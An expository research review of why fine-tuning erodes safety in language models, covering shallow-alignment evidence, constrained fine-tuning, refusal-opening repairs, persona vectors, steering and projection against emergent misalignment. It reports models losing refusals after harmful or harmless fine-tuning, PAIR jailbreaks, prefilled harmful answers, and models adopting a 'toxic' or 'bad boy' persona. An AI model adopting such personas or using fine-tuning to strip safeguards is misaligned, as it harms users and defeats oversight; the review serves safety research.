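When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They measured the loss and the gradient at each position in the answer, and both were largest at the first few tokens, where the chat model predicted a refusal but the training data contained something else. Fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions on harmful requests most at those positions.

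However, a shift in the opening words can't fully explain the loss of safety here. Even when its answers were prefilled with 40 harmful tokens, the original chat model gave harmful answers only 57.0% of the time. The fine-tuned model reached 87.9% without prefilling, which is also well above the base model's 68.6%. The prefilled answers came from a different model and may have suited Llama poorly, but the gap suggests that harmful examples also teach a model to continue a harmful answer after the opening.

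The loss of safety is harder to explain when the fine-tuning data are harmless, since nothing in them contradicts a refusal. Qi and colleagues found large gradients at the first tokens there as well. They attribute these to a mismatch in openings: the chat model gives a very high probability to starting its answer to a harmless request with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in a typical dataset go straight to the point. The first training steps therefore change the model's openings a lot. Qi and colleagues suggest that this change also affects responses to harmful requests and disturbs the refusal openings.

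The timing of the damage fits the shallow-alignment explanation. After ten steps of fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was already 22.1%, and after more than 600 it was 25.5%. On a dataset of SQL database queries, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. Nearly all of the damage came while the model was learning the new openings. But weights generally change fastest in these early steps, so the timing alone doesn't show that the openings caused the damage.

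### Holding the first five tokens in place

If the damage enters through the opening, protecting the opening during fine-tuning should prevent it. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes −log π(yₜ), summed over the tokens yₜ of each training answer. Qi and colleagues replaced each of these terms with

−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log rₜ), where rₜ = π(yₜ) / π_aligned(yₜ).

The ratio rₜ is the probability that the model in training gives to the token at position t, divided by the probability that the original chat model gave it. It equals 1 at the start and grows as the model learns the token. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), levels off when z is large, so raising rₜ further improves the training objective less and less. The constant βₜ sets how soon this happens at position t. Dividing by βₜ and multiplying by 2 makes training begin at its usual speed, whatever βₜ is.

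The gradient of the new term equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight,

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ).

At the start of training, rₜ and the weight are both 1. If training then makes a token ten times as likely as it was, a βₜ of 2 reduces the weight to 2/101, or about 0.02, and learning at that position almost stops. With a βₜ of 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

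When the fine-tuning data is harmless, this objective includes no harmful requests. It limits how much the first words of the model's answers to harmless requests can change, and it protects refusals only if those words are linked to the first words of its answers to harmful requests, as they would be under the spillover account.

To check that the position of the constraint matters, Qi and colleagues also tried the same βₜ at every position. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which originally had an attack success rate of 0% to 1.5%, a Rouge-1 score of 25.5% on dialogue summaries and an accuracy of 25.5% in school mathematics:

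| Training data and measure | Ordinary | Opening constrained | All tokens, β = 0.1 | All tokens, β = 0.5 | All tokens, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples, attack success | 88.9% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| "Obedient agent" examples, attack success | 79.5% | 8.1% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| Dialogue summaries, attack success | 23.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Dialogue summaries, Rouge-1 | 51.7% | 50.1% | 51.7% | 49.8% | 42.5% |
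| Mathematics, attack success | 3.3% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 41.7% | 37.4% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% |

For harmful data, the ablation supports the shallow-alignment explanation. A weak constraint on every token barely helped, but tightening it on just the first five tokens prevented most of the damage. A strong constraint on every token was safest, but it ruined the model's performance at mathematics. A closer control would apply the strong constraint to five tokens in the middle of the answer and leave the opening free. Without that control, the ablation shows that constraining the opening is enough to prevent most of the damage, but not that constraining five tokens elsewhere would fail.

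For harmless data, the table tells us much less. The weak constraint on all tokens worked almost as well on dialogue summaries as the constraint on the opening, even though it hardly restrains anything. The likely reason is warm-up. In the constrained runs, Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because the constraint has no force while rₜ is still 1. They then tested the two ingredients separately:

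| Training data | Ordinary | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the constraint provides most of the protection, which is right for harmful data. On dialogue summaries, however, the constraint alone achieved nothing, while ten gentle warm-up steps at the start prevented nearly all of the damage. Warm-up takes no account of position, so it would help equally whether the damage came from large early changes to the openings or from large early steps that pushed the weights in directions safety depends on. The success of constrained fine-tuning on harmless data, the case that most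 needs explaining, therefore does little to favor shallow alignment over interference.

### A refusal opening as a repair

Guo and colleagues tested a repair rather than a preventive method like constrained fine-tuning. They first strengthened the safety of two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training one on 256 safety examples and the other on about 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. Both copies then had an attack success rate of 0% on the same 330 requests, as judged by GPT-4o mini. Five passes of full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the rate to 85.7% for the first copy and 59.6% for the second.

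The repair began every answer with a fixed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", and let the damaged model continue. It cut the rates to 34.85% and 2.12% without changing any weights. Guo and colleagues reason that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so whatever the model needs in order to refuse must have survived fine-tuning.

Models that never had safety training put this inference in doubt. Qi and colleagues had already tried five refusal openings on base models:

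| Model | Attack success, no opening | With a refusal opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 with 256 safety examples, after fine-tuning | 85.7% | 34.85% |
| Llama-3.1 with 10,000 safety examples, after fine-tuning | 59.6% | 2.12% |
| Llama-2-7B base | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% |
| Gemma-7B base | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% |

The Llama-2 base model had no safety training, yet starting its answers with "I apologize" cut its rate of harmful answers to 14.4%, and starting them with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut it to 2.1%. A base model predicts likely text, and writers who apologize and decline to do something rarely go on to do it. A refusal opening is therefore likely to work whether or not fine-tuning has erased the earlier safety training.

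The opening worked less well on one of the damaged models than on the base models. It removed 59% of the unsafe answers from the copy with 256 safety examples, but at least 76% of those from the Llama-2 base model. The studies used different models, phrases and judges, so this comparison is rough. A proper control would give the same phrase to the Llama-3.1 base model and have the same judge score the answers.

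The difference between Guo and colleagues' two copies is better evidence that some safety training survived fine-tuning than either drop by itself. Both copies had the same architecture and the same kind of harmless fine-tuning, but the one with more safety training continued the refusal far more reliably. Something learned from those 10,000 examples probably remained in the weights. It may have been quite narrow, such as a tendency to continue phrases like "I'm sorry", since the examples included thousands of GPT-4o refusals.

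### What the opening can still tell us

A defender of the explanation can accept all this and reply that the repair's success still shows that the first few words of an answer determine the next few hundred. On this view, the repair was never meant to prove that safety survived fine-tuning.

Experiments outside fine-tuning support this reply. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had chat models write a short assessment of each request, then the word COMPLY or REFUSE, and then the answer. When the researchers overwrote the decision with REFUSE in 104 test conversations, the answers were safe in every case, even from models that had only their makers' ordinary safety training.

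Forcing COMPLY made the models without the added training much less safe, while those with it stayed far safer. The added training must therefore have changed what the models did after the decision as well as the decision itself. The same test could help to diagnose a fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning has changed only the opening of its answers, the model should behave like the original once both have begun to comply. If it is less safe than the original, fine-tuning has also damaged what follows the opening.

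A matched control for a refusal opening should fix the first word without suggesting a refusal. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, tested "Hi" as this control on 50 harmful requests disguised by PAIR, an automated attack. Without a defense, the attack succeeded against the chat model Vicuna-7B 88% of the time. Starting the answer with "Hi" lowered this to 46%, and starting it with the word that usually began the model's own refusals, mostly "I", lowered it to 6%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the corresponding rates were 18%, 18% and 0%.

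So the choice of word matters a lot, although for Vicuna, fixing the first word had a sizable effect whichever word was used. Gu and colleagues conclude that the right word activates safety patterns the model has learned. But they didn't test a base model, which might also be more likely to decline after "I" than after "Hi".

Forcing an answer to start with "I" is less disruptive than forcing a fixed apology, which would spoil every harmless answer, because "I" can begin "I'm glad you asked!" as easily as "I cannot". Still, it raised Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions from 12.0% to 20.8%. Llama-2's rate rose only from 41.2% to 42.4%.

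A better test of whether a model can still refuse on its own supplies no part of the refusal. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) interrupted harmful answers partway through and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The marker contains no words of refusal, so a model that then refuses is not just continuing a refusal written for it. Without the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, but with it the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

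They also report that their method withstands later fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data. But this result is for a version in which a separate classifier reads the activations at the marker and stops the answer if it detects harm. A classifier may detect harm in the activations of a model that would no longer refuse, so the result shows only that the model's activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

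An answer that opens with an intact refusal isn't guaranteed to be safe either. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage inserted later can turn even a long refusal into a harmful answer.

### Early in the answer, late in the network

Qi and colleagues use "shallow" to describe position in the answer, but writers often confuse this with depth in the network. At any position in the answer, the decision to refuse could form in an early, middle or late layer.

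*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also distinguishes behaviors by how many components carry them. It cites research that traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and other research that found as few as 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect. These findings concern refusal in particular models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that locating refusal in a few components doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

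Guo and colleagues look at depth in the network, and trace the loss of refusals to its last layers. Part of their evidence comes from the Fisher matrix, which Springer and colleagues used in their curvature theory. Guo and colleagues estimated it separately for each weight matrix, from the gradients of the log-probability of refusals to 100 harmful prompts. For comparison, they did the same with correct answers to 100 science questions.

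Sharpness here is the largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly a small change in the worst direction affects the behavior. For refusals, the largest eigenvalues made up 49.1% of the total over the top 64, compared with 27.1% for science. This fits the idea that few directions matter for safety. Safety training had reduced the sharpness of refusal about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer. The corresponding rise for science was 1.2-fold.

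This rise in sharpness may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The estimate multiplies gradients together, and those gradients are small when the model already gives refusals a high probability. Safety training would shrink them for that reason alone, and fine-tuning that made refusals unlikely would enlarge them again. That wouldn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, so the measurement probably does show something about location. It doesn't show whether sharpness rose before the refusals were lost.

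The other evidence comes from activation patching, in which the experimenter copies activations from one model into another. Guo and colleagues ran the safe model and the fine-tuned model on the same harmful prompts and looked at the position where the first token of the answer appears. There they computed a refusal margin m, the highest score of any refusal token minus the highest score of any compliance token. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations after a given layer with those of the safe model, and computed

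effect = (m_patched − m_damaged) / (m_safe − m_damaged).

An effect of 100% means that the patch restored the whole margin. The effect grew from layer to layer and reached 96.9% at the last layer. Copying in the other direction made the safe model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

The 96.9% is weak evidence about where the damage arose. After the last layer, only a rescaling step and the matrix that turns activations into token scores remain, so a model given the safe model's final activations must produce almost the same scores as the safe model. The missing 3.1% would come from small changes that fine-tuning made to those two steps. The gradual growth over earlier layers is also hard to interpret. The activations after each layer include the effects of all the layers before it, so damage spread evenly through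 the network would also produce a rising curve. Swapping only the last layer's weights between the two models would be a better test, since it would leave the damage from earlier layers in place.

The margin and the patching both concern only the first token of the answer. They are consistent with the view that refusal fails at the opening, but they can't show whether later tokens changed too.

### Data chosen to avoid conflict, and more of it

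A simple version of the interference explanation is that harmless examples erode safety because a few of them happen to move the weights in the same direction as harmful training would. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data, then fine-tuning on the 100 with the weakest match. The attack success rate of the Llama model with 256 safety examples still rose to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. For the model with 10,000 safety examples, the rates were 54.55% with the weakest matches and 63.4% with random examples.

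Under another ranking method, the low-conflict examples did more damage to that model than random ones, 70.61% compared with 63.4%. Avoiding conflict therefore helps somewhat, but not reliably. This is a problem for the simple version but not for Springer and colleagues' theory, which predicts that training starts without conflict and later turns toward the safety directions.

Guo and colleagues also trained the damaged models on a few refusals. Ten of these safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did the same in models fine-tuned on 5,000. They take the speed of this recovery as further evidence that the model's internal representation of harm survived.

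Gentler fine-tuning methods mostly delayed the damage rather than preventing it. With LoRA, the attack success rate of the model with 10,000 safety examples was only 11.0% after 100 Alpaca examples, but it rose to 31.2% after 5,000. With ASAM, a training method that favors solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss, the rates were 42.1% and 49.4%. The refusal-opening results come from the runs with 100 examples, so they don't show how well an opening would work after 5,000.

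Full fine-tuning damaged much more than refusal in the Llama model with 256 safety examples. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% before fine-tuning to 52.5% after 100 Alpaca examples and 30.6% after 5,000, when guessing would give 25%. A shift in the first words of answers can't easily explain a loss that large, which looks more like general interference with the weights. The shallow-alignment explanation fits the Qwen2.5-7B result better, because that model lost most of its refusals but kept nearly all of its knowledge. With the same 256 safety examples, its attack success rate rose from 0% to 72.4% after 100 Alpaca examples, while its MMLU score fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%.

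## The persona-shift explanation and repairs by steering

A model could also lose its refusals and keep its knowledge if fine-tuning changed the character it plays. A model first learns to predict text from many kinds of speakers, including swindlers and villains, so it has to learn how each kind talks. Chat training then makes the helpful assistant its default character. According to the persona-shift explanation, fine-tuning can make another character more likely, because one change of character may improve the model's predictions on every training example at once. The new character also affects answers to unrelated questions, which would explain why a model fine-tuned only on bad car advice might suggest robbing a bank.

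The matching repair, steering, needs a direction in the activations that corresponds to the new character.

### How to compute a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the method. The experimenter picks a trait, such as evil, and writes two instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that rules it out. The model answers questions under both instructions, and a judge discards incoherent answers and those that don't follow their instruction. For each remaining answer, the experimenter averages the activations at one layer over all of the answer's tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the average for the answers that show the trait, h̄₊, and the average for those that don't, h̄₋:

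v = h̄₊ − h̄₋.

Whatever the two sets of answers have in common cancels out. Everything else stays in v, so a vector for evil may also contain rudeness or a preference for short answers. To steer the model, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to the activations at that layer while the model writes:

h ← h + cv.

A positive c strengthens the trait and a negative c weakens it.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed such vectors at successive stages of pretraining for OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, and those from early stages still steered the finished chat model. So fine-tuning only has to strengthen a direction that existed before any safety training, rather than create a bad character.

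### Whether the directions track changes in conduct

If the explanation is right, the models that fine-tuning has moved furthest along v should show the trait most strongly. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predicted and could control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar with their "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o. Across the kinds of training data they examined, the rise in this direction's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the model's answers became mildly misaligned only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The direction is therefore a useful early warning, but this also means that a model can move some way toward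 the toxic persona without visibly behaving differently.

Correlations like these can't establish a cause. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), which also attributes emergent misalignment to a change of character, calls its evidence from persona vectors correlational. Experiments that add or remove the directions provide stronger evidence.

### Steering after training and during it

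The obvious repair is to subtract the unwanted trait's persona vector whenever the fine-tuned model generates text. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds that vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterward.

This looks backward, but simple arithmetic shows why it can work. Let a be the amount of the trait that best fits the training data, c the amount that the experimenter adds, and w the amount that fine-tuning writes into the weights. Training pushes the total, w + c, toward a, so it ends with

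w = a − c.

Suppose a is 4. Ordinary fine-tuning, with c = 0, leaves the model with 4 units of the trait. If the experimenter supplies all 4 units during training, the bad answers are already probable, so training does not move the weights toward the trait. Once the experimenter stops adding the vector, the model has none of the trait.

The same formula predicts that steering away from the trait during training will make it stronger once the steering stops. With c = −4, the weights have to supply 8 units to fit the data, and all 8 remain when the steering is removed. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports this effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 24.2% of open-ended questions. When it was steered away from the misaligned persona during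 the same training, the rate was 49.7%. Steering with random vectors of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, so the increase depended on the direction.

If the training data don't push the model toward the trait at all, a is 0 and preventative steering should leave the model with less of the trait than it started with. Chen and Arditi (2025) found this in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct medical answers, which did not by itself make the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts. With preventative steering, its scores for sycophancy and inventing facts fell from their normal levels to about zero.

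Chen and Arditi also compared the drawbacks of the two methods. They taught the same model 1,000 facts that dated from after its original training, which made it more likely to make up other facts. Then they steered it just strongly enough to bring that tendency back to its original level.

| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | about 6% | original level |
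| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% | not the source of the cost |
| Subtracting the vector afterward | 37% | much lower |
| Adding the vector during training | 79% | nearly unchanged |

Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning changes every answer, including those in which the model should state something it has just learned. Preventative steering is applied only during fine-tuning, so the model later runs without intervention and avoids most of this side effect.

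### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

To find a persona vector, an experimenter must choose the trait in advance. Wang and colleagues instead searched for whatever fine-tuning had changed in the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. Each feature has its own direction in the activations. They compared the features' average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, took 1,000 candidates with large increases, and steered GPT-4o with each one.

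Wang and colleagues chose ten features by how well steering with them could cause and suppress misalignment. The strongest, the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others concerned sarcasm. Some success at steering was to be expected, given how the features were chosen. The same features also worked in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, which is stronger evidence.

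The written reasoning of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, is more direct evidence. After reinforcement learning rewarded a version without safety training for producing insecure code, that version sometimes described itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

Models that never had safety training can become misaligned too. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became about as misaligned as the ordinary version when both were fine-tuned on bad advice. That model had no trained refusals to lose, so its misalignment is evidence against the view that emergent misalignment is just safety erosion. Under reinforcement learning, the versions of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary ones.

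Wang and colleagues quickly repaired a misaligned model by training it on harmless data. After 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, about 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, cut it to 0.5%.

The model further trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one further trained on secure code. The health advice had therefore repaired the model's general conduct better than its habit of writing insecure code. We would expect this if good advice in any field made the assistant character more likely again. But harmless training might also have suppressed the bad answers in some other way.

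### Steering four open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the feature search on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. They also fine-tuned the same models on good advice in the same fields, to cancel out features that only reflected the topic. Bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), sarcasm and manipulation. It weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity.

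About a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected could make an aligned model misaligned. One feature raised Gemma 3 27B's misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. In three of the models, they also steered with random features from the same shortlist. These produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. This makes it unlikely that just any feature that changes in fine-tuning can cause misalignment, but it doesn't show how often a random feature would repair a misaligned model.

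The features were less predictable as repairs. Steering against one feature in Gemma 2 brought the misalignment rate close to 1% after all three kinds of bad training. But steering against the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. Strengthening the safety features that fine-tuning had weakened worked about as well as weakening the bad ones. So a successful steering repair did not necessarily reverse the change that caused the damage.

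*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a repair that restored a model's honesty but removed only part of its misalignment. Training on risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering toward honesty raised that score to 74.6–79.4%, well above the original, but the model still gave misaligned answers 20.8% to 24.2% of the time, so lost honesty can't have been the whole problem.

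### Removing a persona subspace

Projection can also act on activations instead of weight updates, and it then removes a direction altogether, however much of it the activations contain. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, the operation is

h ← h − UUᵀh.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf applied this to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using directions computed before any bad training. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the wording was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. This avoids a weakness of ordinary persona vectors, which compare answers with different wording. The directions for medicine, finance, sports and code overlapped far more than expected by chance,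 so Nadaf treated them as one shared persona subspace.

The table shows the effects of removing this subspace and the results of a similar test by Drake and Eberstadt on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice.

| What was removed, and when | Effect on misalignment | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace, throughout training (Nadaf) | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace, after training (Nadaf) | reduced by 36% | increased by 1.6% |
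| The model's own persona direction, after training (Drake and Eberstadt) | 21.4% → 9.8% | about 22% |

In Nadaf's experiment, projecting out the persona subspace during training prevented all of the misalignment, but doing so afterward eliminated only about a third of it in one model and half in the other. Misalignment therefore needed the subspace to form. Removing it later may have been less effective because the finished models had other ways to produce the same behavior, or because projection was a weaker tool at that stage.

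The direction also has to suit the model. When Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on medical advice, the second model stayed misaligned. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 after a correction for directions in which all activations vary a lot. The misaligned persona is therefore better understood as a family of partly related directions than as a single direction.

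Nadaf's random control removed the same number of directions as the persona subspace, at the same layers. But a few random directions out of 5,120 carry little of the model's activity, while the persona directions may carry much more, so removing them may disturb the model more. Nadaf did not run a control matched for activity. The persona subspace also overlapped with a direction for the ordinary assistant character, but misalignment still fell to 0.0% when Nadaf left that direction intact.

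The more serious problem is that the projected model also failed to learn its narrow task. The share of its answers that followed the bad training fell from 90.2% to zero. Perhaps giving reckless advice even in one field requires the reckless character. Or the projection may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, which would prevent misalignment without showing how fine-tuning normally produces it.

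Editing the weights worked no better as a repair. Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight updates of three misaligned models and found no useful reduction in misalignment. This edit is much like a projection repair for interference. The component made up only 0.3% of the update, but the method for translating the persona subspace into weights was crude, and a better one might identify a larger component to remove.

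### Why one constraint failed and another held

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent the shift with a penalty instead of a projection. They found 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment. During fine-tuning, they penalized any increase in a harmful feature's activity z above its level z⁰ in the original model:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ max(0, z − z⁰)².

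A similar term, whose strength is set by the constant λ, penalized decreases in features that misalignment weakens. In one pass of training on incorrect financial advice, a strong penalty cut the misalignment rate from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers became incoherent. A weaker penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training, while the models still gave the narrow bad advice nearly as often as before. Nadaf's projection failed to achieve both results. The penalty also balanced safety and task performance better than preventative steering or steering after training.

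The protection faded when training continued for more passes, even with strong penalties. Misalignment returned even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers, so its return did not depend on those layers learning to work around the blocked features. Copying the original model's activations into layer 20 as the fine-tuned model wrote its answers removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal had to be present there already. They then found new features at layer 20 that could steer misalignment, and adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower. Misalignment had apparently returned through directions that the original penalty did not cover.

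Nadaf's projection still held after a second pass. This may be because a projection makes a change impossible, while a penalty only adds to the loss, so training may still make the change if it reduces the rest of the loss enough. But that difference doesn't explain why training used other directions in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's work, since a hard projection of the same 20 features would have left those directions just as open.

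Coverage is a better explanation than hardness, because Nadaf removed a subspace shared by several fields at three layers, while the penalty covered selected features at one layer. The two experiments also used different models and data, and Nadaf's model never learned the narrow bad behavior. To separate hardness from coverage, an experiment would have to apply a penalty and a projection to the same directions in the same model.

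### Characters that blur together

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that bad training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. On this view, the differences between all the characters have become cruder and the model plays each less consistently, so the assistant may not have changed into a particular villain.

In one experiment, two GPT and two Qwen models played 100 characters and rated 30 moral questions from 0 to 5, ten times each. Some versions of the models had been fine-tuned on insecure code and others on secure code. In GPT-4o, ratings of 0 or 5 made up 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Across the four models, a measure of how consistently a character repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. In one of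 the Qwen models, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer independent directions after insecure code. None of the models showed a detectable loss of general knowledge after fine-tuning on insecure code, so a broad decline in ability probably doesn't explain these changes.

The comparison with secure code limits what these results can explain. Training on secure code made the models much less consistent, but GPT-4o's alignment score rose slightly, from 93.2 to 95.7 out of 100. A model can evidently play its characters less consistently without becoming misaligned.

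Collapse would also be hard to repair by steering, since adding the same vector to every answer can't restore distinctions that the model has lost. The near-complete repairs by Vetter and colleagues suggest that at least the assistant character survived. But they tested eight open-ended questions, and a model could answer those well while its other characters remained hard to tell apart. Costa and Vicente don't claim that collapse happens instead of a shift toward a darker character, and both could happen together. Giving their questionnaire to a misaligned model before and after steering would show whether the repair restores the distinctions or only the assistant's good behavior.

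### The missing test on harmless data

Nearly all the misaligned models in these experiments were trained on bad examples, and even bad examples don't always produce the persona shift. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Most of the tests count malicious answers to questions such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and a model that answers those kindly may still explain how to build a bomb.

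To test whether persona shift explains ordinary safety erosion, researchers would have to fine-tune a chat model on harmless data until it stopped refusing, steer it against a persona vector, and count its refusals. They would also need to steer with a random vector of equal length as a control. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Work on an "assistant axis" comes close in method. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, computed average activations for hundreds of roles and subtracted their mean from the average for the default assistant. The result is a direction v that measures how assistant-like the model currently is. Their repair, activation capping, acts only when the model has drifted too far from the assistant:

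h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5, and the position is 3, capping adds 2 units of v. If the position is 6, capping does nothing. Lu and colleagues tested capping in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with prompts that told the models to play harmful characters. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of ability.

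In those tests, the prompt had changed the character, but the weights had not changed. A model that has lost its refusals through harmless training may still be in its usual position on the axis, in which case capping would have no effect. Measuring that position would be a simple first test of the persona-shift explanation. Even if steering worked, refusals might not return. When Lu and colleagues steered models toward the assistant, most of the improvement came from harmless answers to harmful questions, and refusals rose only slightly in some models.

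Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, did measure answers to harmful requests, but they studied prevention rather than repair. They fine-tuned three models on examples of invented facts or sycophancy while adding the matching persona vector. The table gives attack success rates without steering and at the greatest steering strength, and how much of the trait remained at that strength. Without steering, trait scores were 89% to 100%.

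| Model | Invented facts: attack success | Trait left | Sycophancy: attack success | Trait left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

If refusals depended on these traits, they should have improved most where the trait fell most. But in Llama, the vector for invented facts greatly reduced unsafe answers while the model went on inventing facts. The vector for sycophancy removed most of the sycophancy, yet unsafe answers became slightly more common. Each result comes from a single run, and the experiment had no random vector for comparison. An evil or overly compliant character might also matter more for refusal than either of these traits.

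A persona vector can affect refusals directly if it partly overlaps with the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) measured cosine similarities of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen between a compliant persona and the refusal direction. With both directions scaled to length 1, subtracting ten units of the persona would add about two or three units of refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that removing the refusal component from steering vectors reduced their effects on safety. The missing test would also need to remove this component, since otherwise a persona repair might succeed just by pushing the model to refuse. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) steers models after fine-tuning, but it adds a vector to a space associated with safety, so it doesn't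 test whether their character has changed.

There is also little sign that harmless data shifts the model's persona. Chen and Arditi's model still scored about zero for evil after training on correct medical answers. *Objective Matters* tested inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts. The method made models more resistant to attacks, but their personas drifted about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning, so safety can change without a matching change in the measured persona. However, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment in GPT-4o after five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written data, though the model had also become slightly incoherent.

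The quick repairs with harmless data make it harder to explain the loss of refusals as a persona shift. Training on correct health advice brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal, but in other experiments, training on harmless instructions made safe models stop refusing. If harmless training eroded refusals by making a bad character more likely, it would be odd for similar training to bring back the good character. The datasets were different, so these results may not conflict. An experiment could train a misaligned model on correct health advice and track both its malicious answers and its refusals, to see whether one kind of safety can recover while the other declines.

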